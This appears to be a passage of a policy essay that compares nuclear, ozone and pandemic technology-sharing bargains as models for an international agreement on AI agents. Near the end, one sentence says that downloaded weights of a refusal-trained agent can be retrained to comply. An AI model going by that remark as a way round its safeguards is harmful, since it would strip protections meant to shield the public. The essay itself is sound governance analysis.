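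Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) similarly found that countries that received IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) attributed the danger to a narrower class of transfers, namely bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

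India, the best-known example, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor.

The main counter-evidence is Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Miller objects that an agreement is a poor measure of what a country received, because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Miller therefore compared how often countries with and without power reactors started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000.

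| What counts as a nuclear energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, with an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which may explain why the second row seems to support Fuhrmann. When Miller allowed for this, countries with an energy programme had about 1.4 times the odds of seeking weapons as those without, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. In the same calculation, a strong industrial base raised the odds about sevenfold. Among the countries that sought weapons, four of nine with an energy programme got them, against three of eight without.

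Miller's percentages imply only about 15 new weapons programmes in the whole period, four of them in countries that were building or running power reactors. No statistical method can establish much with so few cases, and Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited power. Still, the data make a very large effect of power reactors unlikely.

The studies also disagree less than their titles suggest. Fuhrmann counts training and research reactors, which Miller leaves out, so the Canadian reactor in India falls outside Miller's measure. Miller argues that a power programme creates political obstacles to building a bomb, but doesn't deny that nuclear knowledge helps. The programme attracts inspectors and spies, and makes the country dependent on foreign fuel and parts that it would lose under sanctions. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for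 the most common type of reactor. Iraq, Israel and North Korea all built secret facilities without a working power programme.

Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil cooperation may often hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons. Whether or not that is right, the restraints Miller describes come mostly from conditions that suppliers attached to their help. A country that received the same technology with no inspections and no need for further supplies would not face them.

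### The complaint of two classes

India's test led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its members agree on the export rules, and most of the countries that buy from them have no part in the decision. In 1978, as Miller recounts, the United States began requiring buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The group adopted the same rule in 1992.

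In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the proposal failed to win agreement, and that the Obama administration later tried to get some partners to give up the technology in separate treaties. The treaty already divided states by whether they had nuclear weapons, and many developing countries thought such limits would also divide them by civilian technology, despite Article IV.

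The suppliers' case for restricting enrichment technology is reasonable on technical grounds. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and a country with only a few reactors can usually buy fuel for less than it would cost to make. But in 2008, at American urging, the suppliers undermined their own rule by exempting India from the requirement for full inspections. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested bombs, yet it could now buy reactors on easier terms than countries that had kept their promises under the treaty for decades.

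Inspection has had mixed results. Roberts points out that the IAEA has to promote nuclear power, prevent its military use and improve its safety without a clear order of priority, and that its inspectors can't be relied on to respond quickly enough if a state diverts material to weapons. Such bargains also depend on American promises, which Miller (2024) writes that other countries trust less after the experience of Iran, Iraq, Libya and Ukraine. The United States also has less to offer now, because it sells a smaller share of the world's civilian nuclear technology.

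### The ozone bargain

In the 1980s, people used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Rich countries used most of them, but China and India planned to make many refrigerators, and their growing use of CFCs could have cancelled out cuts elsewhere.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India did not consider that enough, since they would still have to pay for new factories to solve a problem others had caused. In London in 1990, governments agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

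The fund finances individual projects and national plans. If a factory fills its refrigerators with a CFC, for example, the fund can pay for pumps and storage tanks suited to a substitute, staff training, and the destruction of the old equipment, but not for a general expansion of the business. For larger national plans, it releases the money in instalments, usually after an independent reviewer has checked that the country met its last target.

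Rich members pay into the fund according to the UN's scale of contributions, and governments set its budget every three years. The budget grew from $240 million for 1991 to 1993 to $965 million for 2024 to 2026, partly because the protocol now also covers a group of chemicals that warm the climate. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund. If they have to vote, a decision needs a majority in each group. A similar double majority might keep an AI agreement from serving only the countries that lead in AI.

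By the early 2020s, the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund had approved about $4 billion. Its projects were meant to end the use of nearly 300,000 tonnes of ozone-damaging chemicals and the production of about 200,000 tonnes, weighted by the damage each chemical does. Rich countries stopped nearly all production and use of CFCs in 1996, and developing countries did so in 2010. Every UN member has joined the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it originally set out to control.

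### Why compliance and technology transfer supported each other

Article 5 of the protocol stated that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on receiving money and technology. If these did not arrive, a country could report the problem, and the other members could not begin proceedings against it for breaking the limits until they had met to consider what to do. Donors therefore lost some of the restraint they wanted if they failed to pay, and recipients could lose later instalments if they missed their targets. Both sides delivered in small steps over many years, so neither had to trust the other with everything at once.

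The protocol also banned trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and later in some products that contained them. A country that wanted to export refrigerators had a strong reason to join. The economist Scott Barrett gives these measures much of the credit in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). They can't be the whole explanation, since China and India had large home markets and refused to join until they got the fund.

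The leaders also had unusually strong reasons to pay. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the cuts would bring Americans benefits worth more than 100 times the cost, mainly by preventing skin cancers. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes.

Technology was harder to obtain than money, especially where companies owned the substitute for CFCs. Indian firms complained that the companies with the patents on HFC-134a, a leading substitute in refrigerators, asked too much for the technology or would share it only through a joint venture that they controlled. Greenpeace helped develop a refrigerator that used ordinary hydrocarbons instead and let anyone copy the design, and Chinese manufacturers adopted it in the 1990s.

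Some producers broke the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Governments could discover the violations without inspecting factories because the chemical had spread through the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments could measure it.

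### Virus samples for flu vaccines

Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu samples led to the World Health Organization (WHO) framework of 2011. Under it, companies that use WHO's laboratory network together pay $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run when the framework began. Companies that receive the viruses also sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10% of its vaccine in a pandemic and reserving at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price.

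WHO has signed such contracts with about 15 makers of vaccines and drugs and expects them to provide more than 400 million doses in the next flu pandemic. The yearly payments have already gone into laboratories and planning in poorer countries. Nobody knows whether the doses will arrive, because there has been no flu pandemic since the framework began. A government that wants to vaccinate its own people first could stop a company from exporting doses, despite the company's contract with WHO.

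The framework exists because the exchange was specific, in that vaccine makers needed to know which flu strain was spreading and some of the countries where new strains appeared could withhold it. The contracts also settled most of the terms before an emergency. In 2009, during the last flu pandemic, WHO had to ask for vaccine donations while rich countries were already buying. It sent about 78 million doses to 77 countries, mostly after the worst had passed.

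### COVAX in 2021

The framework covered only influenza, so it did not apply to Covid-19. In 2020, WHO and its partners created COVAX to buy vaccines for many countries together and share them fairly. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

COVAX had to compete with rich countries as a buyer because it had no samples to withhold and nothing else they needed, and it was late. By the end of 2020 it had raised about $2.4 billion for poorer countries, while the United States alone had committed more than $10 billion to its own vaccine programme. *Reserving Coronavirus Disease 2019 Vaccines for Global Access* (Anthony So and Joshua Woo, 2020) reports that governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses through advance orders by mid-November 2020. Just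 over half were for high-income countries, which have 14% of the world's people.

COVAX also relied heavily on a single manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections in India rose steeply, the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports, and the institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. Any government might have done the same. So a developing country can also cut off supplies to other countries, and a contract with a company doesn't bind the government of the country where its factory is.

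The number of doses delivered also overstates their usefulness. Many were donations that arrived close to their expiry date. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mainly because they would expire too soon. COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, two years later than planned for that total.

### The missing annex to the Pandemic Agreement

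WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 that extends the exchange beyond flu. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, tests and medicines available to WHO as they produced them, donating at least half of that share. The United States, where several of the largest vaccine makers are based, took no part in the final negotiations and has since left WHO.

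The members left the details of the exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. They were supposed to finish it by May 2026 but needed more time (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement without the annex, so the promise of doses isn't yet legally binding. After two more weeks of talks, which ended on 13 November, members hoped to submit a finished text in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

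The most important dispute is over who must sign a contract. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July that developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. A company could then design a vaccine from a sequence without anyone knowing it owed something in return, and the country that found the virus would have no guarantee of getting the vaccine.

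Developed countries reasonably worry that paperwork could slow researchers down and lead to deaths. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna had designed its vaccine within days. But the leverage countries once had from holding samples is disappearing for the same reason. Indonesia could withhold a physical sample, but once someone has published a sequence, researchers can use it without permission from the country where the virus was found. A short registration with a standard contract, signed before an emergency, would cause little delay.

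Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, lists other questions that were open in the autumn: the definition of a dangerous pathogen, the choice of laboratories and databases, and the body to which an advisory group should report. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which generally sides with developing countries, and says that some delegations saw no reason to rush because so much was at stake. But if a pandemic began before the agreement took effect, poorer countries might again have to rely on donations.

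### Conditions that made the promises reliable

| Condition | Nuclear energy | Ozone | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the leaders be refused something they needed? | Partly: states could refuse to join the treaty, though few were able to build a bomb | Yes: growth in China and India could have undone the leaders' cuts | Yes for flu samples; no for COVAX |
| Was money fixed in advance? | No: contributions to the IAEA's fund are voluntary | Yes: a three-year budget with a set share for each donor | Yes for flu, at $28 million a year; no for COVAX |
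| Could delivery be checked? | Partly: inspectors can visit declared sites but may miss secret ones | Yes, through factories, trade records and the air itself | Yes: anyone can count doses, but often too late to help |
| Could access be withdrawn? | Yes for fuel and parts; no for knowledge | Hardly, once a factory had new equipment | Yes, until the doses left the factory |

The ozone agreement does well on every row, and COVAX does badly on every row except the checking of deliveries. Three cases can't show which condition matters most, because the favorable conditions tend to occur together. Donors who need something are also more willing to commit to a fixed amount of money and accept checks. The ozone problem was also easier because it involved a few dozen chemicals and few producers, and affordable substitutes soon appeared.

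Funding that donors fixed in advance seems to have helped even when the sums were small. The flu framework has paid for laboratories for more than a decade on $28 million a year. COVAX eventually raised far more, but only after richer buyers had taken the early vaccine supply.

### How AI agents differ

Hosted access to an agent resembles imported reactor fuel, because a few suppliers control it and can attach conditions. If Miller is right about nuclear power, this dependence might make the customer's government more careful. But a provider can cut off a hosted agent in an hour, whereas a reactor usually runs for a year or more before it needs new fuel, which leaves time to negotiate or find another supplier.

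The IAEA keeps about 90 tonnes of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan as partial insurance for members whose supply fails for reasons beyond their control, such as a political dispute. A stock of model weights could offer similar protection and would cost almost nothing to store. Unlike stored uranium, though, the weights would lose value quickly as better agents came out.

The ozone fund could release money in stages as factories closed. Open weights are more like a published virus sequence, because the developer loses its leverage once it releases them and can then withhold only the next model.

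The greatest difference between AI agents and nuclear technology is that an agent's civil and military uses run on the same model. Nuclear technology has at least a physical step between the two. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, while a practical warhead needs at least 80%, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. A state has to do the further enrichment in a plant that inspectors can look for. The IAEA can also count the material, and it pays special attention to quantities of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

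Nobody can divide an agent's skill at programming in this way. A model that repairs one hospital's software can look for flaws in another's, without new equipment or any material that an inspector could weigh. Someone can copy the model to a few disks in an afternoon. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but the number would not show whether the agents there were checking invoices or preparing an attack.

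The ozone fund avoided this problem because it paid for substitutes. A refrigerator factory got a chemical that cooled food without destroying ozone, so each country that received the technology made the others safer. The nearest equivalent is an agent trained to refuse dangerous requests. Unlike the refrigerator chemical, however, the agent can become dangerous again if the customer can download the weights, because someone can then retrain it to comply.

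AI agents also change too quickly for an exchange planned over two decades. Developing countries had until 2010 to give up CFCs, and the technology they were waiting for did not change much in the meantime. A promise of a particular AI model would be worth little after a year or two, so the contract would have to specify how capable the agent must be compared with the best one on sale.
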